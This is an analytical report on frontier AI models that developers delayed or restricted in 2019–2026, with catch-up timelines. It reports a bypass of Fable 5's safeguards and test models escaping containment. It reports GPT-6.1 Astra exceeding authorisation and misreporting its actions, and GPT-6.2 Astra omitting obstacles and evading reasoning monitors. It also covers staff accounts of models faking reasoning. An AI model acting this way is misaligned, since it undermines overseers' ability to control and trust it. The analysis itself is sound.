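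VulnCheck also traced 442 entries in the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. Defenders may have fixed the rest in time, or the flaws may never have been worth attacking. The figures don't distinguish between these explanations, and they don't include attacks nobody has noticed.

Companies can fix their own code much faster. Anthropic reported in May that business customers had used Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. In November it said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). It also planned to adopt a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws from January 2027. That would give attackers less time to find a flaw before users hear of it, but maintainers who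 could not keep up with a 90-day limit will struggle to meet a 30-day one.

### How soon others caught up

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told Wired in April that people should prepare for such abilities to be broadly available in "6, 12, 24 months", according to The News International's *Project Glasswing explained*. A rival matched one of Claude Mythos Preview's results much sooner than that.

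The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, tests models on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network. In April, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. In May, a newer version completed it in six of ten, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. OpenAI had equalled the April result within eight weeks of Anthropic's announcement, and nine to fourteen weeks after Anthropic's staff began using the model. The true gap was probably shorter, because OpenAI must have built GPT-5.5 before the institute could test it.

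Ten attempts are too few to rank the models with confidence. A model with a true success rate of 45 per cent would complete three or fewer of ten attempts about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often. The newer Mythos Preview may therefore have been twice as good as GPT-5.5 at this task, or no better. The institute also supported Anthropic's account in one respect, having reported by late May that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks.

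Even so, the result suggests that the restriction probably did not keep this level of ability from everyone else for long. OpenAI had no general access to Mythos Preview, so it is unlikely to have caught up by copying the model's answers. It was probably already far along in developing a comparable model in April. Anthropic wrote in May that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview, and it presented Glasswing as a short head start for defenders.

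A model that matches Mythos Preview on a test also may not give criminals the same ability, because its commercial version may refuse requests that the test version carries out. Criminals would gain most from an open-weight model of equal strength.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos Preview. On 9 June it released a model of that kind. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic had built two products on the same underlying model: Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and went to the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

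Fable 5's most important safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look like hacking. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too. If a classifier blocks everything close to harmful, an attacker who tricks it slightly will usually get something harmless. Anthropic said it had doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before launch.

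This partly explains how Anthropic went from inadequate safeguards to a release in under three weeks. Blocking nearly all security work is much easier than separating good uses from bad ones, and Anthropic put up with annoyed customers to release the model's other abilities. But in April it had chosen to hold back the entire model, including its abilities in ordinary programming and research. If broad blocking was good enough in June, a cruder version might have allowed a somewhat earlier release. Rivals' progress would have given Anthropic a reason not to wait for better safeguards, though Anthropic did not give this as a reason.

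Anthropic kept its word about Mythos Preview, since Fable 5 was a newer model. As with Sora and o3, the public got a different version from the one the company had announced. A model of this class became available for ordinary work 63 days after the announcement and 105 days after internal use began. The strongest hacking abilities stayed restricted for longer. In August, Anthropic let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5, but without direct control of the model (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). They received a list of flaws and suggested patches, and could not ask the model for an exploit. On 6 October, Anthropic opened three levels of access for security professionals, who had to apply.

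### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, three days after Fable 5's public release. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described the order as an escalation in the US use of export controls on advanced AI.

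The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models on the same material and reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from China, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tested, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

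If that is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing new, and the suspension took a useful product from the public for little benefit. But Anthropic had a strong incentive to reach that conclusion, and the government has not published an assessment of the Amazon report. Officials also had to act before anybody knew whether a method that unlocked one mild ability could unlock more dangerous ones.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it said blocked the Amazon method more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused harmless programming requests more often. The government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 was available again the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's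 *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access, before release, to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* presents this offer as one of the reasons the dispute ended. In the earlier cases, the developer alone decided how long the public waited, but here a government withdrew a model that its developer wanted to sell.

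### Publicity, computing capacity and public models

Anthropic was accused of seeking publicity over Mythos Preview, as OpenAI had been over GPT-2. In June the security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. His complaint about the details was fair, because outsiders could check only the few flaws that Anthropic had described publicly. The later disputes over severity show why outside checking mattered.

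Publicity is a poor explanation for the restriction as a whole, although Anthropic certainly benefited from the attention. Mozilla shipped 271 real fixes, and the UK institute ran its own test. Anthropic had also published cryptographic hashes of many unfixed flaws. A hash is a short code computed from a document that reveals nothing about its contents but lets anyone check later that the document has not changed. If Anthropic had invented its findings, publishing the hashes would have risked exposure. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* shows that some specialists took the danger seriously in April, although they too depended heavily on Anthropic's account.

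Some sceptics suspected that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone. Mythos Preview's high price suggests that it was expensive to run. When Fable 5 returned in July, most subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on it, and after a week they had to pay extra. A chip shortage may therefore have made the April decision easier, but it cannot explain why Anthropic kept restricting Mythos 5 after 9 June. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share an underlying model, differ mainly in their safeguards, and should cost about the same to run, yet Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public and limited Mythos 5 to vetted users.

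Schneier also said it was "just not true" that Mythos found vulnerabilities better than other models. Mozilla's tenfold increase over Opus 4.6 and the CyberGym results are evidence against him, and are hard to dismiss as marketing. The curl reports and the May result for GPT-5.5 support him. Both sides can be partly right, because Mythos Preview was probably well ahead of anything the public could use in early April, but much less clearly ahead by the time Schneier wrote in June.

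Anthropic's comparison of models after the Amazon report is inconclusive because it tested whether weaker models could find flaws that somebody had already located. That is easier than searching a large program for a flaw nobody has noticed. A fair test would give each model the same unexamined software, the same budget and no hints, then count the vulnerabilities that maintainers confirmed.

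## GPT-6.1 Astra and the models kept internal in late 2026

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after tests in which the model went beyond what users had authorised and misreported its own actions. OpenAI was more worried about this behaviour than about people misusing the model, which was Anthropic's reason for restricting Mythos Preview. Earlier in September, OpenAI had released the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, despite giving it the highest possible risk rating for hacking.

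OpenAI and Anthropic also paused or postponed training that autumn, and news reports often confused these decisions with the decisions about release. A company can pause training while still selling its existing models, or shelve a release and continue training.

| Date in 2026 | Training | Release |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI pauses its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | |
| 3 September | | OpenAI begins releasing GPT-6 Astra |
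| 20 September | OpenAI stops training its most capable models | |
| 28 September | | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 30 September | | Google announces Gemini 4 Argon, for selected users only |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training | |
| 17 November | | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces that it has postponed pre-training its next model | Anthropic says it is holding back new models |

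### GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating

OpenAI warned on 7 August that it could not rule out a "Critical" cybersecurity rating for Astra, which it had not yet released. Critical is the top level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for rating dangerous abilities. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a model at this level could, with the right tools and access, find new flaws in secure systems and work out how to exploit them without human help.

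That summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during tests that were supposed to be contained. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited both the company's own incident and the early evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. The company restarted the run on 28 August.

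OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing Astra two days later, starting with selected organisations. It limited the strongest hacking functions to a small group of testers, and the public version refused advanced hacking requests. Anthropic had done much the same in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Astra's release began only 27 days after the first warning, on 7 August, but OpenAI must have had a working model before that date, so it held Astra back for longer.

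Refusing dangerous requests helps against malicious customers but does much less to stop a model from launching attacks nobody asked for. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release Astra for unrequested supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software or services it relies on. The tests took place in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web reported that Astra carried out such attacks in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The results came out on 28 September, more than three weeks after GPT-6 Astra went on sale.

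### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On the same day, OpenAI said it had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It had planned to use the model in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, for longer jobs with less supervision. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as telling the *Wall Street Journal* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what it was authorised to do and for telling users what it had done. Mint adds that the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, or used outside tools when this was unsafe.

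Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models, meaning that it gave up less often when a task became difficult, but that the same persistence could lead it to do things nobody had approved. Suppose a user asks a model to repair a website's payment page, but the repair needs a password the user has not supplied. A lazy model would stop there, while a persistent one might find the password in a colleague's files, use it, and report only that the page now works. Training that rewards the working page, regardless of how the model fixed it, encourages this kind of unapproved action.

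Few customers would want such a model, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back as well as a safety reason. It was also under legal pressure. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reported that Florida's attorney general, who had sued the company in June, was asking a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks. Good publicity seems a less likely motive, because OpenAI cancelled the release a day before its annual developer conference and on the day Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5. But OpenAI does not appear to have published the test results, so outsiders can't judge how far the model fell short.

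Early reports disagreed about whether OpenAI would release GPT-6.1 Astra. The Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called the decision a delay, and Mint called it a pause. Asianet Newsable said OpenAI would not launch the model and would train its underlying version further for later GPT-6 models. Later events fit Asianet Newsable's report best. On 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) described the earlier version as scrapped.

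### GPT-6.2 Astra and the same faults

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the replacement as the company's new frontier model for the hardest projects. If OpenAI built it on the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, as it had planned to do with later versions, the public got an improved form of that model less than two months after the original was due.

It is less clear that OpenAI had fixed the faults. In the new model's system card, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra in most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1 Astra partly for a similar fault. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and it showed more signs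 of recognising that it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, good results are weaker evidence of how it will behave for customers.

Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI is losing ground if the scores merely stay the same, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the problem itself to get harder. OpenAI could answer that customers were no worse off in most respects than with GPT-6 Astra, which they already used, but that model is a low standard given how often it attacked outside targets in the British simulation. Only OpenAI can make the comparison with GPT-6.1 Astra that would show what it achieved in those 50 days.

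The new model was also the first OpenAI released with a "High" rating, one level below Critical, for AI self-improvement, the ability to help build better AI. OpenAI gave only a small approved group access to the version that refused fewer hacking requests. It was still competing with Anthropic. It launched the model two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, and said the model beat Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost.

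### Eleven days without training

OpenAI paused training in September after an incident involving a model that it said was not GPT-6.1 Astra. On 20 September, an experimental model that OpenAI was training offline found a way to contact a public chatbot by exploiting a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Mint reports that a monitor alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models, along with any work in which those models used tools.

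The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. If both reports are right, the pause began on 20 September. Bloomberg wrote in mid-November that training had "only recently" resumed, so some work may have restarted later.

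OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra during this pause, but Jain attributed the cancellation to the model's test results. The pause may have contributed indirectly, because OpenAI could hardly retrain the model in time for an October release while training had stopped.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, explains the company's new rules. The rules divide a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's own staff and release to others, and require a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. They also require safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that the safeguards are good enough for what a model can do. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models look for ways out of the closed system. It acknowledges that these measures slow down releases.

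A new system called Control Room can stop a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The software that runs the model needs permission from Control Room before each answer, and if Control Room fails, the model can't answer. The monitor on a training run can also trigger a stop. This should save time, because in September halting the run took much longer than detecting the problem.

Most release decisions in the earlier cases concerned harm that the public might suffer or cause. OpenAI's new reviews begin well before public release, and a model that fails one may never be available even to the company's own staff.

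### What staff told Axios

On 24 November, Axios published a much more alarming account of the two companies' unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said many employees no longer believed the strongest of these models were safe to release. The article reported that these models were far more powerful than anything on sale and hard to control in tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them.

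Some sources thought researchers would find a technical solution, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Several feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

Outsiders can't confirm most of this. Inc. Russia points out that the companies keep the characteristics of unreleased models secret, so nobody else can measure the danger the staff describe. The sources were anonymous, and two dozen people are too few to show how common a view is at companies of this size, especially since worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Outsiders also don't know whether the models were nearly finished products or experiments not yet prepared for customers. GPT-4, for example, was unfit for release when its pre-training ended in 2022, and OpenAI put it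 on sale seven months later.

However, OpenAI's own documents make part of the account believable. GPT-6.2 Astra, which anyone could buy, was already better than its predecessor at evading some monitoring, so stronger internal models could plausibly be better still. OpenAI also told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow releases.

Neither company had adopted a policy of keeping models internal. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) stressed that the companies had confirmed specific safety measures but not a general halt, and that OpenAI added another new model to ChatGPT the day before the Axios article. The article's headline called the models "too powerful to ever release", which overstated what several of its sources believed.

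### Would internal use be safer?

Keeping the strongest models within the labs would stop criminals from using them and make it much harder for rivals to distil them. The companies could still make money. Mills reports that some people favour keeping the most capable models internal while letting outsiders benefit through products for particular fields, such as science and mathematics.

Anthropic disagreed that this would be enough. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," a spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company was also responsible for how it trained models and used them internally. A lab's own staff may give a model more freedom than a customer can. According to IT Home, an internal model at OpenAI may have access to the company's messages, code and some of its computing infrastructure. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra describes how a model doing research could falsify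 test results or plant weaknesses in research software. The damage could go unnoticed at the time and carry over into later models.

Keeping models internal would do little to slow the competition between labs. In September Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. AI Futures recommended almost the opposite, that releases be delayed only if development and internal use also slowed.

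There was also new evidence that internal use speeds up research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that AI accounted for around 80 per cent of the speed-up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that the plausible range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

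Anthropic had estimated in April that Mythos Preview helped far less than would be needed to double the company's rate of progress. METR measured something different, over a longer period and with several models in use, so the two estimates don't necessarily conflict. But if METR is roughly right, a lab that keeps its best model to itself may still use it to pull ahead, and outsiders will find it harder to tell how far ahead the lab is.

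### Mathematics from unreleased models

In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model it had not released, The Next Web reported. Many included proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such a check could contain errors.

A result from Anthropic was better known than any of these. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, used an unreleased research version of Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. It states that, apart from one well-understood set, all the points where the function equals zero lie on a single line.

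Exame reported in November that the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, said they had formally verified the proof. If they are right, a mistake in the reasoning is very unlikely. Formal verification can still mislead if the statement entered in the computer differs from the one mathematicians have in mind, or if the proof relies on an unproven assumption. People have to rule out both by reading the statement and the list of assumptions, which is far quicker than reading the whole proof. Verification also doesn't show how much of the work Claude did and how much Alpöge did. Exame points out that a correct proof is no evidence that the model is safe to use for anything else.

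Both models were only partly withheld. The public could not use either one, but any mathematician could read and build on their results. This access is very limited, because the developer chooses which questions to ask and which answers to publish. Readers see 722 manuscripts without knowing how many attempts failed, so they can't work out how reliable the model is. Competitors can also distil much less from finished proofs than from a model they can question at will.

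### Google's Gemini 4 Argon

Google also restricted its strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September. At first, only selected cybersecurity workers could use it, through a programme called Fairwind. Xataka (2026) reported that Google planned to open the model to paying customers and AI Ultra subscribers once it had passed more safety tests.

Almost all the published test results for Argon came from Google, because so few outsiders could run the model. Xataka complained that the industry was asking for trust while making its claims harder to check. It also pointed out that restricting a model protects the developer's lead as well as the public. In the same week, OpenAI said it had shut down a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and attributed the campaign partly to people linked to the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

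Google did release some Gemini 4 models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan site's hostile article about Amodei's proposals, counts four that Google rolled out between mid-October and 18 November. That count doesn't establish whether or when Argon became available to ordinary customers.

### Anthropic postpones a training run

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he wanted time to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

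The company moved dozens of engineers off capabilities work and onto areas such as safety and monitoring, and more than 100 others were to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei said they would make up for some of the lost time.

Unlike withholding a finished model, postponing pre-training delays internal use and public release together, so it does not widen the gap between what the lab has and what everyone else has. Anthropic also introduced a rule that, for the first 14 days after training, it will not use a new frontier model in research aimed at making later models more capable, although safety research may go ahead. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days.

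Freedom Bunker describes a separate decision by Anthropic to pause the general release of new frontier models until the company gets better at detecting misuse, while Tech Trenches mentions a hold on only some newer models. The narrower description seems more likely to be right, since Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 to the public on 9 November, along with a restricted Mythos 5.2.

Tech Trenches, a blog whose author is deeply sceptical of Anthropic, asks how anyone outside the company could know that the training delay happened, since nobody else saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus on 26 October. The blog accepts that the schedule probably did change, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Investors were not put off, and Anthropic's shares rose almost 16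 per cent on the day of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy them that day.

Outside evaluators could in principle check both the delay and the claims made to Axios. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs have since provided less access than they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

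A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a limit on how far AI systems may surpass people. Companies would raise the limit in steps as they showed they could control each new level of ability. The two men named no threshold and did not explain who would enforce one.

Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because, in his view, only a few months usually separate the leading American labs, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. That lead may look smaller to someone who compares only the models available to them. On 4 November, 62 days after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index, according to Freedom Bunker. This is weak evidence, because it is a single ranking on a partisan site and Kimi K3.1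 Pro still scored lower. Even if the figure is correct, Amodei could still be right about the lead, because no public ranking includes the models that American labs have kept internal.

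## What the delays bought and why they ended, compared

The delays below lasted from 50 days to almost 21 months, not counting Voice Engine, which OpenAI has still not opened to everyone. Developers seldom say when they finished training, so several delays are measured from the announcement date and were actually longer.

| Model | Delay | Form | Reason given | Work done meanwhile | First match | What ended it |
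|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Feb to Nov 2019 | Smaller versions first | Misuse | Misuse studies, detector | OpenGPT-2 (open), Aug 2019 | Little misuse seen, last step judged small |
| LaMDA | May 2021 to Feb 2023 | Announced, not released | Safety, fairness, reputation | Training for safety and accuracy | Perhaps ChatGPT, Nov 2022 | ChatGPT's success |
| First Claude | Spring or summer 2022 to March 2023 | Internal | Fear of a race (given later) | Safety research, results unknown | Perhaps ChatGPT, Nov 2022 | Rivals' progress |
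| GPT-4 | Aug 2022 to March 2023 | Internal, with early use in Bing | Safety | Better refusals, fewer false answers | Closed: by March 2024. Open: probably July 2024 | OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough |
| Sora | Feb to Dec 2024 | Announced, few testers | Unfinished model, safety, computing | Faster model, filters | Unknown, but rivals were on sale by autumn 2024 | Faster version ready |
| Voice Engine | Late 2022 onwards | Partners only | Impersonation | Consent checks | Unknown, but start-ups sold voice cloning by March 2024 | Not ended |
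| o3 | Dec 2024 to April 2025 | Announced, not released | Plan to build it into GPT-5 | Cheaper version | Preview: unknown. Released version: July 2025 to Jan 2026 (open) | GPT-5 late, cheaper version ready |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April to June 2026 | Selected organisations | Hacking | Software fixes, classifiers | GPT-5.5, April 2026, on one test. Open: unknown | Better safeguards, according to Anthropic |
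| GPT-6.1 Astra | Sept to Nov 2026 | Internal | Unauthorised actions, misreporting | Unknown | Unknown | Successor ready |

Only two of the nine cases ended with the developer releasing the model it had held back to the public: GPT-2 and, after months of further training, GPT-4. In the others, people got a successor or a reworked version, or are still waiting. The end dates therefore mostly show when customers could first use something comparable.

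### How fast others catch up

In 2022, Ben Cottier studied how GPT-3's abilities spread, in research for Rethink Priorities. He compiled case studies of nine language models, using papers, correspondence with developers and his own estimates. He found that most developers reached GPT-3's level by making fairly small changes to published methods. He knew of only two groups that set out to copy GPT-3, Meta and the research collective EleutherAI, and only Meta had succeeded.

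Cottier counts seven months from GPT-3's publication in May 2020 to a better model (DeepMind's Gopher) and 23 months to an equally good open one (Meta's OPT-175B). But in *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022), he estimates that OpenAI had finished training GPT-3 by October 2019. Counting from then, the lags are about 14 and 30 months.

The followers also sat on their models. DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020 and published it a year later, and Meta took four months to publish OPT-175B after training it. To find how far apart two developers really were, we have to compare the dates on which they finished:

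gap between completions = gap between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

That gives 26 months (23 + 7 − 4) for GPT-3 and OPT-175B, and 14 months (19 + 7 − 12) for GPT-3 and Gopher. The October date is Cottier's best guess, so both results could be off by a month or two.

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5, so on scores alone Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind.

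The scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times on random resamples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. This lenient rule explains why the average is four months rather than the six Epoch AI gets by requiring a higher score. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

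Public tests probably make open models look better than they are. Epoch AI says open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models?* found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's figure, the real lag would be seven or eight months. However, people who run private tests often use open models through outside hosting companies, which may degrade the models' performance.

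The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only hacking ability. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, which models attempted five times each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February.

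The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. The main one is a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released the previous November. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations, and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to stick to a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underrated them.

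Both organisations count from the day a closed model was released, which leaves out any time its developer spent using it privately. Suppose an open-weight model equal to Claude Mythos Preview had appeared on 9 October 2026. It would have come four months after Fable 5, the first model of that class on general sale, but six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and seven and a half months after Anthropic's staff first used it. Epoch AI also can't score a model on its index without enough public test results.

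Release dates can also hide delays by open-weight developers. Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai was delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights to complete its safety work.

### Lags for GPT-2, GPT-4 and o3

OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 20 August 2019. Gokaslan and colleagues mention that release in their announcement of OpenGPT-2, their copy of the model, which they published before the end of the month. OpenGPT-2 therefore appeared 187 to 198 days after OpenAI announced GPT-2 and 66 to 77 days before OpenAI released the full model.

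How long open models took to match GPT-4 depends on the test. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, and identifies Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as the open model that replicated GPT-4's ability. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, about 16 months after OpenAI released GPT-4 and 23 months after OpenAI finished pre-training it.

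Epoch AI's scores are consistent with an earlier match. Mixtral 8x22B, which the French company Mistral released in April 2024, scored 121, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4, but their uncertainty ranges overlap. It also scored within a point of the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

Two models are possible matches for o3 on the same scores. The July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B came within 1.5 points of o3, well inside the margin of error. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than o3 in January 2026.

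| Closed model | Open-weight match | Months from start of delay | Months from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenGPT-2 | 6 | −2 |
| GPT-4, lenient standard | Mixtral 8x22B | 20 | 13 |
| GPT-4, WeirdML | Llama 3.1 405B | 23 | 16 |
| o3, lenient standard | Qwen3-235B | 7 | 3 |
| o3, higher score | Kimi K2.5 | 13 | 9 |

The o3 figures are the least certain because the delay began with a preview that OpenAI never sold and that cost far more to run than the version it did sell. An open model that matches the version sold may still fall short of the preview.

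### Safer behaviour

Developers can measure improvements in a model's behaviour better than any other gain from a delay. OpenAI roughly doubled GPT-4's accuracy on questions that invite common falsehoods, and Google raised LaMDA's share of safe replies from 88 to 95 per cent. But any usable product would have needed some of the same training. No developer has published which work it would have skipped had it been less cautious, so outsiders can't tell how much the caution added.

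The 2026 delays achieved less. Anthropic made Fable 5 safer largely by having it refuse a lot of harmless security work. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra kept a faulty model from customers, but its replacement still sometimes left problems out of its reports, so the 50 days don't seem to have been long enough to fix the underlying fault.

### Time for defenders

AISI describes the open-weight lag as preparation time. Defenders can use a closed model as soon as it is released, while attackers have to get past its safeguards or wait for an open model with similar abilities. Defenders get this time even if the developer withholds nothing. Restricting Mythos Preview added the 63 days before Fable 5's release, plus the few weeks that some partners had before the announcement.

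If AISI's lag of four to seven months held for Mythos Preview, an equally capable open-weight model would have appeared between early August and early November 2026. AISI warned against such predictions because its data did not show whether open models could repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

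Moonshot's Kimi K3 came closer but was still well behind. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the British and American institutes tested it on 41 vulnerabilities from Chrome's JavaScript engine. The leading US models averaged 76 per cent. Kimi K3 scored far lower, though it beat GLM-5.2. Its safeguards did not stop it from writing exploits.

By the autumn, attackers no longer needed a model as capable as Mythos Preview to do damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a study from 29 October in which GLM-5.3 used security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had been one of the quickest to benefit from Mythos Preview, but even its users were exposed between the publication of a fix and its delivery. The head start helped organisations that could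 finish a repair within weeks much more than it helped the open-source projects with thousands of unpatched flaws.

### Knowledge about misuse

OpenAI learned the most about misuse from GPT-2, partly because people could use the smaller versions while it held back the larger ones. Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible attackers into three types: people with few skills, programmers able to build a malicious tool, and well-funded groups such as those working for governments. They concluded that less skilled attackers were a less immediate threat than OpenAI had thought in February. They also thought media attention to GPT-2 had caused the early talk of misuse, so publicity about the delay probably prompted some of the interest in misuse that the delay was meant to discourage.

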